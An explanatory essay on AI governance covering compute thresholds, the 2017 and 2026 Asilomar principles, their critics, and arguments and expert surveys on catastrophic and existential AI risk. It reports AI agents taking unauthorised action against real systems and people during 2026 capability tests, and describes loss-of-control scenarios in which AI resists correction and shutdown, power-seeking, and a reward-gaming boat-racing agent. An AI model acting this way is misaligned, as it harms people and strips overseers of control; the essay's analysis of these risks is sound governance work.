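# How AI governance principles treat capability caution and catastrophic risk from general AI

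## What AI principles are and which risks they distinguish

AI principles are published norms for developing or using artificial intelligence, with no legal force of their own. Researchers, companies, governments and international organisations have written many lists of them since 2017. Most lists cover fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Fewer also address what AI might become. An early example is the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. One of them, "capability caution", advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities where experts have no consensus. Another calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

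Legislatures have since passed laws on the most capable AI models, some of them aimed at similar dangers. It is hard to establish how much the principles influenced these laws, partly because "high-risk", "systemic", "catastrophic" and "existential" are not levels on a single scale, though they sound as if they were.

### Principles, commitments, standards and statutes

Lawyers call rules that public institutions enforce hard law, and norms without that backing soft law. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies a similar split to AI ethics, which can inform either enforceable regulation or looser social norms. Most international texts on AI are soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several texts, including the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and a G7 code of eleven voluntary commitments for developers of advanced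 models. The OECD principles have 47 adherents. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is one exception because it is a treaty, but its obligations are principles that each country puts into effect through its own law.

A voluntary commitment is narrower than a principle, because a named company promises to do something. In July 2023, for example, leading AI companies made a set of safety promises to the White House. Outsiders can then ask whether the companies kept their promises, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does. However, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the companies define the risks, choose the criteria for judging their own performance and revise the commitments on their own, and when one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

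Technical standards are more detailed. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems in terms that an auditor can check. Following a standard is normally optional, but legislators can make it mandatory by referring to it in a statute, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls incorporation by reference. European law also gives some codes and standards legal weight without making them mandatory. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models that a developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by following an approved code of practice. Meeting a harmonised standard goes further by creating a legal presumption that the developer complies.

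A statute adds power over companies that would rather not cooperate. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such powers are still uncommon. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the European Union and nineteen countries that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

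### Four kinds of risk

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if people use it for a sensitive purpose. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the main areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. Its provider must run a continuous risk management process and complete a conformity assessment before putting the product on the market, because a biased ranking could deny thousands of people jobs. But no plausible failure of such a tool would kill large numbers of people. The classification also doesn't depend on general capability, so a small model that only sorts CVs is high-risk just as a large one is.

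Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and several laws set numerical thresholds for it. A model poses such a risk if, for example, it gives an amateur decisive help in making a biological weapon. The danger comes from what the model can do, whatever use its developer markets it for. The developer might offer it as a chat assistant or a programming aid, neither of which is a high-risk use, so a general model can carry a catastrophic risk without being a high-risk system. Both labels can apply if an employer builds a hiring tool on the same model.

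Schwab and colleagues explain that rules about uses tend to miss this because a developer fixes a model's capabilities in training, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single product reveals the whole range. They point to July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, and a regulator who looked only at products in use would have seen none of them.

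Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is a permanent loss of control, in which AI systems resist correction and shutdown and determine the future in humanity's place. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic by any definition, but it would not be existential if societies recovered.

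The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks that come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the statutory wording, which includes harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other firms build on one model. The term comes from finance, where it describes a failure that spreads through the banking system. Only some systemic risks are catastrophic. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, gives the example of a slight bias in a model, which matters little in a product with a few hundred users but a good deal in one that half a continent uses.

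Planning in proportion to expected impact requires an estimate of that impact. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or size of a bad outcome. Suppose an accident would kill a billion people. If its probability is one in a hundred, the expected toll is ten million deaths; if it is one in a million, the expected toll is a thousand. Advice to plan in proportion gives little guidance to someone who cannot tell which probability is right. But the uncertainty does not justify assuming the lower one, and capability caution rests on a similar idea.

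### Why laws count training compute

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous capabilities need a way to identify the relevant models early, preferably before they are finished. Most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its theoretical peak. At that rate, about a thousand of those chips would need a year to reach 10^25, the threshold in the AI Act.

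Heim and Koessler's case for the measure begins with scaling laws, the empirical finding that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. The practical advantages seem at least as important. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model. A cloud provider can confirm the compute figure without seeing the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms.

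For large language models of the usual dense transformer design, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, plus about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

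6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is well above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below California's threshold of 10^26, so its developer would face the extra European duties, but the model would not meet California's definition of a frontier model. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent in such estimates, which is too small to move this model past either threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of almost the same size, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

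Developers can instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Third parties could verify compute with either method if they were given the figures, but they often lack them. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. In its own checks, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

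### Where the measure fails

*The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold is effective only if advanced models require large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. The second condition becomes harder to meet as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for that estimate. If compute needs halve every 8.4 months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. If they halve every 14.3 months, it would take about 1.7 × 10^25, which is still above it.

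The decline may be steeper for some developers than for others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older type of network to transformers and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, developers with modest budgets have gained less from better algorithms than the average suggests.

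Changes in training method have probably weakened the measure more. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training, the long first run on a mass of text, than in the post-training that follows. Developers then found ways to teach models to reason step by step during post-training. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still outperformed it at coding and search. This shows that a newer and better model can score lower on the measure, but not that compute has stopped mattering, since Epoch expected total compute to start growing again with the next generation.

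Developers can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model work longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it, although many of the techniques available at the time stopped helping after a point. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates another gap in what thresholds cover, because the Commission's guidelines don't require the small model's developer to count the compute used to train the large one.

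A fixed threshold can catch too many models as well as too few. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommends using compute to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It is also unclear whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models it catches are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it.

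*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes defining the frontier by results instead, covering general-purpose systems whose benchmark performance is no more than a year behind the best. This tracks capability more closely than compute does, but nobody can apply it before a system exists, and it could miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere. Heim and Koessler's modest position holds up fairly well. They argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine, then use tests of the model to decide what its developer has to do.

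### How to tell whether a principle influenced a law

The most direct evidence that a principle influenced a law is a citation. If a statute, or the official analysis that legislators receive with a bill, names a principle, then the people who worked on the text knew of it. In a small technical example, a footnote to the compute formula in the Commission's guidelines cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. But a citation does not prove that the cited text changed the law, because legislators sometimes endorse a text after they have made up their minds.

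Shared people or organisations are another kind of evidence. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper on compute thresholds and the 2025 study for the Commission. The study's editors report that the pool of fifteen outside experts behind it also gave input on the Commission's guidelines during a public consultation. Ideas could have reached the drafters this way, but the overlap doesn't show which ones they adopted, since officials ignore much of the advice they receive.

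Shared wording or structure is weak evidence on its own. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the Commission's guidelines use the same phrase. The study came out after the guidelines, but the experts had been at work since September 2024, ten months before the guidelines appeared. The two texts alone don't show whether the experts copied the Commission, and the Commission may well have taken the phrase from them.

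Two documents can also resemble each other because both draw on a third. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* notes that some writers on AI ethics took their main principles from biomedical ethics, in which doctors should respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. A company's AI principles and a national statute might both mention avoiding harm for that reason, even if neither drafter had read the other's work. Legislators may also be reacting to the same events as everyone else.

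A similarity between two documents is stronger evidence that one borrowed from the other when the shared element is unusual. "Safety" and "transparency" appear in so many lists that sharing those words is almost no evidence of borrowing. A shared specific number is better evidence. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 of 2025 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. This is probably not a coincidence, but it suggests that SB 53 took the figure from the executive order or an earlier source behind it, not from a list of principles.

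## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that the institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, held on the Californian coast in January 2017. There are 23 principles: five on the conduct of research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues". Most of the first eighteen would fit into any list of AI principles, since they cover topics such as safety, privacy and shared prosperity. The last five, which deal with how capable AI might become and with catastrophic and existential risk, are less common.

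### How the institute arrived at 23 principles

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Future of Life Institute developed the principles. Its staff reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats from AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and merged those that overlapped. They then surveyed the people they had invited to the meeting, who suggested changes and additions, and brought a heavily revised list to it. Small groups there discussed the principles, wrote several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only the principles that at least 90 percent supported.

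Ariel Conn, who handled the institute's communications, interviewed some of the signatories. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin says he signed because the principles were "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House. This overlap also makes the principles' influence harder to establish, because a general idea found in both a law and the Asilomar list may have come from one of the documents that the institute's staff had read.

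The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, another attendee, was less impressed. His Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a lunch session at which "a bunch of geniuses" debated "generic platitudes". Some rolled their eyes at the project, others became emotionally invested in it, and people at a few tables reportedly nearly came to blows. He also thought the conference had spread the belief that everyone valued research on AI's goals, whether or not everyone did. The 90 percent threshold is more impressive because researchers who publicly doubted superintelligence attended, but the broad wording must have made it easier to reach.

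It is unclear how many people voted on the principles. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical paper on the principles, put attendance at over 1,000, but the institute's records do not support that figure. Its conference page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), names 157 people, one of them unidentified, including both those in the group photograph and those who missed it. Blue and Hogan may have mistaken a count of signatories for a count of participants. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported more than 1,500 signatures within weeks of the meeting. The California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a later resolution that reprints the principles, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others as signatories.

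If all 157 people voted, a principle could pass with fifteen against it, and the opponents could differ from one principle to the next. The institute's account includes no tally for individual principles, and the conference rules barred people from reporting who said what. The thousands of people who signed the principles later had no say in the wording.

### Capability caution

Principle 19 states in a single sentence that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is "no consensus". The Asilomar AI Principles do not explain who "we" are, which experts would have to agree for a consensus to exist, or how confident an assumption must be to count as strong.

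The principle concerns the assumptions people make while doing other work, such as writing a law, and does not require anyone to build, test or stop anything. A legislator would be ignoring it by leaving biological weapons out of a bill on the assumption that AI could never help anyone make one. A legislator who thought such help unlikely would still be following the principle if the bill required regular reviews of the evidence.

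The institute's own commentary goes further than the principle. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) wrote that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". The technology site Gizmodo also went beyond the principle in its 2017 report on the conference. It correctly described the principle as advice against grand claims about AI's maximum potential, but then restated it as a warning that people should never underestimate artificial superintelligence.

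Read literally, principle 19 rules out strong assumptions about upper limits on AI capabilities, including the assumption that there are none. A planner might think there is a 20 percent chance that AI stalls below the level of human experts, a 50 percent chance that it roughly matches them and a 30 percent chance that it far exceeds them, and prepare for each. Planning as if AI were certain to far exceed human experts would need a separate argument.

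Conn's word "safer" suggests a rule for action more than a belief about AI. One argument for such a rule is that people should prepare for the high end of possible capabilities if being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reasons this way in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017). He points out that researchers in cryptography and complexity theory assume the worst case by default, and argues that people who work on AI safety should likewise assume that AI will become "maximally capable". If they are wrong, he says, "we will still be in great shape".

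That last step holds only where preparing too much does little harm. This is often true in cryptography, where a longer key might slow a program slightly. But preparing for unlimited AI could mean giving up medicines that AI would have helped to discover, or giving a few governments sweeping control over computing. Cryptographers also limit their worst case. They usually assume that an attacker knows exactly how the cipher works and has an enormous but finite amount of computing power, then look for a design that would withstand the attack. No safeguard would work against an AI that could do anything, so assuming such an AI doesn't help anyone choose between safeguards.

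Other signatories agreed with principle 19 for different reasons. Stefano Ermon of Stanford told Conn that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, and that it is better to play it safe when prediction is so hard. His reasoning is close to the principle as written, although the difficulty of prediction is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either rapid progress or an upper limit on AI capabilities.

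Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM, worried about losing benefits. "I don't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be," he said, objecting more to restricting AI than to making assumptions about it. His IBM colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and AI could achieve together.

Dan Weld of the University of Washington was the most uneasy. He agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, which would distract people from problems such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill. The principle makes no claim about timing, though Conn's and Gizmodo's interpretations suggest that Weld was right about how people would read it. The terrorist is a less convincing example of a neglected problem, because the damage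 a terrorist could do with AI depends on what AI can do. Anyone who assumed that AI capabilities would stay limited would underestimate that danger too.

A legislator can therefore infer little about which policies the signatories would have favored from their support for the sentence. Yampolskiy's reason for signing implies a need for heavier safeguards, while Banavar's implies a need for fewer obstacles.

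### Effort in proportion to risk

Under Principle 20, people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with "commensurate care and resources" because it could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The principle does not define "advanced" or specify who is responsible for this work.

In Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh observes that principle 20 would apply equally well to the steam engine, social media or fire. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who worked on AI policy, expected profound change well before AI was advanced. Yampolskiy held that it is impossible to over-prepare for human-level AI. If that were true, the word "commensurate" would add nothing to the principle, since no effort could be out of proportion. Blue and Hogan point out that the institute nevertheless quoted the principle in its open letter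 of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Principle 21 is more precise. It covers all risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and requires "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means probability multiplied by harm.

This differs from a precautionary rule, under which people act on the worst case. Suppose that a system has a one in ten thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 100 million people, and a one in ten chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000:

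0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

Under principle 21, the two dangers deserve equal effort, but a planner who acted on the worst case would concentrate on the larger one. Suppose better tests cut the chance of the larger accident to one in a million. Its expected toll falls to 100, and a planner who follows principle 21 can reduce the effort spent on it a hundredfold. A planner who acts on the worst case would change nothing, because the worst case is as bad as before.

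Precaution can work even when nobody knows the probabilities. But it provides no stopping point, and there is often more than one worst case. Banning a powerful model might prevent a catastrophe the model would have caused, but it might also prevent researchers from using the model to stop a pandemic.

Several signatories doubted that principle 21 was clear enough to apply. In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Lin asks whether "commensurate" refers to the probability of a risk, the damage it would do or the product of the two. He also fears that very large numbers would "break the formula every time", as with a disaster that has a 0.000001 percent probability but would affect everyone in the world.

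How far existential risks should dominate planning depends largely on whether future generations count, which the drafters did not say. If a disaster with a one in 100 million chance of happening would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, its expected toll is 80, which is not overwhelming. If the planner also counts ten million billion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected toll rises to 100 million, and the risk outweighs almost everything else even though nobody could measure its probability.

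Yampolskiy argued that even a small probability of extinction has a very large impact, and that nothing could be more important than avoiding it. Bart Selman of Cornell also thought that a small chance of a very bad outcome deserved serious attention, but only from part of the research community. Weld was happy to endorse the principle but again disliked what it seemed to imply. He argued that the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and power to act. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, had hurt no one, but Knight Capital's far less intelligent trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

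Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, raised a different objection. He argued that attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, not to the size of the risk. This seems right. If a million dollars would save an expected 100 lives when spent on a large risk that is hard to reduce, and 5,000 when spent on a smaller one that is easy to reduce, the money should go to the smaller risk first.

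Soares also proposed a version with "more teeth". It stated that machines able to learn and plan as well as people pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled, and it called for extraordinary care and enough trust between research groups that nobody feels pressured to cut corners. This version would have been much clearer, but it might have had more trouble reaching 90 percent agreement, since even the implication of a serious existential risk made Weld uneasy.

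The Future of Life Institute has since moved towards precaution. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), it opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, which is much stricter than the Asilomar principles' call for efforts in proportion to such risks.

### Self-improvement and superintelligence

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Researchers at Asilomar disagreed about how fast such a process would go, or whether it would happen at all. A panel at the workshop just before the conference was titled "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?"

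The principle does not specify any measures or who would impose them. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, because a system might learn to copy itself even if nobody intended it to. It is unclear whether the principle covers a company that uses its current models to do most of the research on the next ones, with a few employees still in charge. No single system would be improving itself, but the effect could be much the same. Legislators have since taken up this problem in bills on self-improving AI.

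Under principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of everyone, not just one country or company. Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious of the principles. He expected everyone to claim that their own ethics were the best, and the drafters named no one to decide between them, so any developer could probably claim to comply. The principle permits superintelligence under these conditions, whereas in 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and strong public support.

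The five principles still have some value despite this, since the organisers' aims were modest. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped to provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Lin thought such norms were much better than nothing, but warned of trouble if they were the main defence.

### The 1975 precedent and the case against Asilomar

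The choice of venue recalled a famous episode in biology, which Blue and Hogan recount. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about the hazards of combining DNA in this way. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a moratorium on the research, and it became the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

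About 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975 with a few lawyers and journalists. They recommended that research resume behind physical and biological barriers to keep new organisms from escaping. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into guidelines for the research it funded.

The 2017 conference has had far less legal effect than the one in 1975, though Yampolskiy suspected that within a decade people would consider it as important. The biologists were addressing a specific technique, had already paused the work, and had a funding agency that could withhold money from laboratories that broke the rules. The AI researchers had not agreed on a hazard or paused their work, and they had no such agency. The institute called for a pause six years after the principles, and endorsements of the principles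 by legislatures such as California's created no duties for developers.

Blue and Hogan object mainly to the 1975 model itself. They draw on scholars who argue that it lets a technology's developers decide which questions the public discusses. In 1975 the experts confined themselves to laboratory safety. Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that experts could do something about. Blue and Hogan object that this excluded the wider question of what the technology was for. They also criticise the 2017 meeting for turning from well-understood risks to speculation about doomsday. These complaints are in tension, but both reflect a concern about who sets the agenda.

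The evidence mostly supports that complaint. The meeting was by invitation, and outsiders could comment on the principles or sign them but not change them. The corrected attendance figure, 157 people rather than a thousand, strengthens the complaint. Alexander noted that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans and lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

However, Blue and Hogan overstate how many scholars were missing from the conference. They name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, as absent, but the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists her and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. The heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division both spoke on the governance panel. Still, the other five scholars Blue and Hogan name, including Timnit Gebru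 and Joy Buolamwini, do not appear in the institute's lists, and inviting a few critics does not amount to public participation.

The charge of vagueness is also largely fair, and it extends beyond the longer-term principles. Principle 1 contrasts "undirected" intelligence with "beneficial" intelligence, but Blue and Hogan point out that something undirected can do good and something controlled can do harm. Principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data others collect about them. Another critical essay, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, warned that without transparency the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably.

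Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended the breadth of principle 1 to Gizmodo: "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." Such breadth is reasonable in a document meant to start a discussion, but it makes it harder to show later that a company has broken a principle. Gizmodo also noted that there was no provision to enforce or update the list.

Blue and Hogan also argue that the process entrenched industry's control over AI governance. They quote Berg's 2008 warning that scientists at publicly funded institutions must act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Senior people from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and OpenAI took part in the conference, and its sponsors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Executives could gain credit by signing a list that placed no burden on their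 companies. But the conference's organiser later demanded that these companies stop training their best models, which it would hardly have done if it existed to serve them. Blue and Hogan concede that this pause conflicted with the industry's pursuit of profit.

Finally, they charge that the institute used the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. They believe this draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and entrenched racism. The institute did want to make concern about superintelligence respectable. Alexander says the organisers placed an afternoon on the subject between sessions on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms so that researchers could attend without embarrassment. The critics' charge also gains some support from the fact that none of the 23 principles mentions bias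 or discrimination.

Most of the Asilomar principles concern matters that don't depend on the distant future, including privacy, explanations for judicial decisions and autonomous weapons. People can also accept principle 21 without being longtermists, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the people now alive would justify a great deal of planning even if future generations counted for nothing.

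### The 2026 principles on nuclear and biological security

In April 2026, a group of specialists in nuclear and biological weapons returned to Asilomar to produce another short numbered list of principles. More than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry met for two days. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out the resulting seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. They call the list the first statement of a continuing "Asilomar Process". It is open to revision, unlike the 2017 document.

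These principles cover a much narrower subject than those of 2017, which let the drafters be more specific. Under them, AI systems must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and people must be able to review and override AI advice even under severe time pressure. Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI involved in nuclear decisions. The remaining principles cover the spread of weapons, the monitoring of peaceful nuclear and biological work, international inclusion, and the use of AI for disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

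Principle 4 makes AI companies responsible for assessing new capabilities before release, considering whether these make it easier to obtain or use weapons, and supporting stronger oversight as the risks grow. The stated reason is that AI may produce "technological shocks" before governments are ready for them. The principle is close to capability caution in spirit, but it specifies what AI companies should do about their uncertainty.

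The 2026 document is also more precautionary than the 2017 principles. Under it, governments should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when these "are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". A system whose effect on that risk is unknown therefore should not be deployed, whereas principle 21 of 2017 would first require an estimate of its expected impact.

Like the earlier list, this one has no means of enforcement. It also less clearly represents the views of the people who attended, because the conference's secretariat adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts, and Berke and colleagues report no vote.

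## Why researchers and legislators took catastrophic risk seriously

The Asilomar principles state conclusions without the reasoning behind them. The usual argument for preparing against an AI catastrophe is that AI may come to exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and that people could misuse such systems or the systems could pursue goals their makers did not intend. On this view, societies have to prepare before anyone can prove that the danger is real, because some of the damage could be irreversible.

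Taking catastrophic risk seriously does not require certainty about any step in the argument, but the probabilities of the steps multiply. Someone who gives a one in two chance to superhuman AI, to serious misuse or misdirected goals if it arrives, and to irreversible damage if that happens would put the chance of an irreversible disaster at one in eight. Someone who gives each step a one in ten chance would put it at one in a thousand. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall estimates.

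### Testing the argument

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, is an example of doubt about AI capability. It argued that developers were not close to building AI that could threaten humanity, because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. It cited OpenAI's trouble with GPT-5 as evidence, but OpenAI released the model a month later and it outperformed its predecessor. The commentary's confidence that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research now looks equally misplaced.

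Its other evidence was a poll in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may be right, but their answer was only about current approaches. A researcher can expect those to fail and still expect someone to find better ones, so the poll doesn't establish the kind of upper limit that capability caution warns against assuming.

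AI could lead to catastrophe without exceeding people at everything. *Extinction of the human species* lists military uses of AI and faster progress in fields such as bioscience alongside the loss of control of a superhuman system. A model that is mediocre at most tasks could still help someone make a weapon. The person supplies the harmful purpose, so this risk doesn't depend on the AI having unintended goals.

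Concern about unintended goals starts from an ordinary problem in training. Developers reward a measurable target, and the system reaches it without doing what they wanted. Brookings describes a program trained to collect points in a boat-racing game, which learned to gather them by going in circles and never finished the race. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a much more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would also have reasons to avoid correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off.

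That idea has some mathematical support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Turner and others that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which is a form of seeking power. But the proof applies only to agents that behave optimally. Whether training produces systems that pursue any goal that consistently is an empirical question, and probably the main one experts disagree about.

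Extinction is certainly irreversible, but it is doubtful that most other disasters are. Uuk and colleagues report a classification that separates "bounded" loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can interrupt it, from "strict" loss of control, where they cannot easily do so. Knight Capital's runaway trading software was a bounded case because the losses ended after 45 minutes. An AI system running on computers that its developer could not reach would be closer to strict loss of control. Some decisions about AI are also irreversible even if the system does not resist. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

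People could wait for proof of catastrophic risk if they could count on a clear warning and enough time to respond. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records, disagreed about whether they could. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of the world's population. They may be right, but it takes years to write laws and to staff institutions that can test models.

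*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, objects that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical because the unknowns grow so quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. This is a good reason not to write detailed plans for one imagined takeover, but a much weaker objection to incident reporting or independent testing, which would be useful under many different futures.

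### What the expert surveys found

Legislators who cannot judge the argument for themselves often turn to surveys of experts. The best known come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The researchers wrote to people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Each person answered only some of the questions, and the researchers randomly assigned three wordings of the question about extinction.

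| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The answers are also inconsistent. The median probability for extinction through an inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general category includes the specific one and so must be at least as probable. Describing how the disaster would happen may have made it easier to imagine.

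Wording can have larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by almost a factor of a million when they had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events. The effect on AI researchers may be weaker because they are more used to probabilities, but Grace and colleagues accept that framing limits how much anyone should read into a particular figure.

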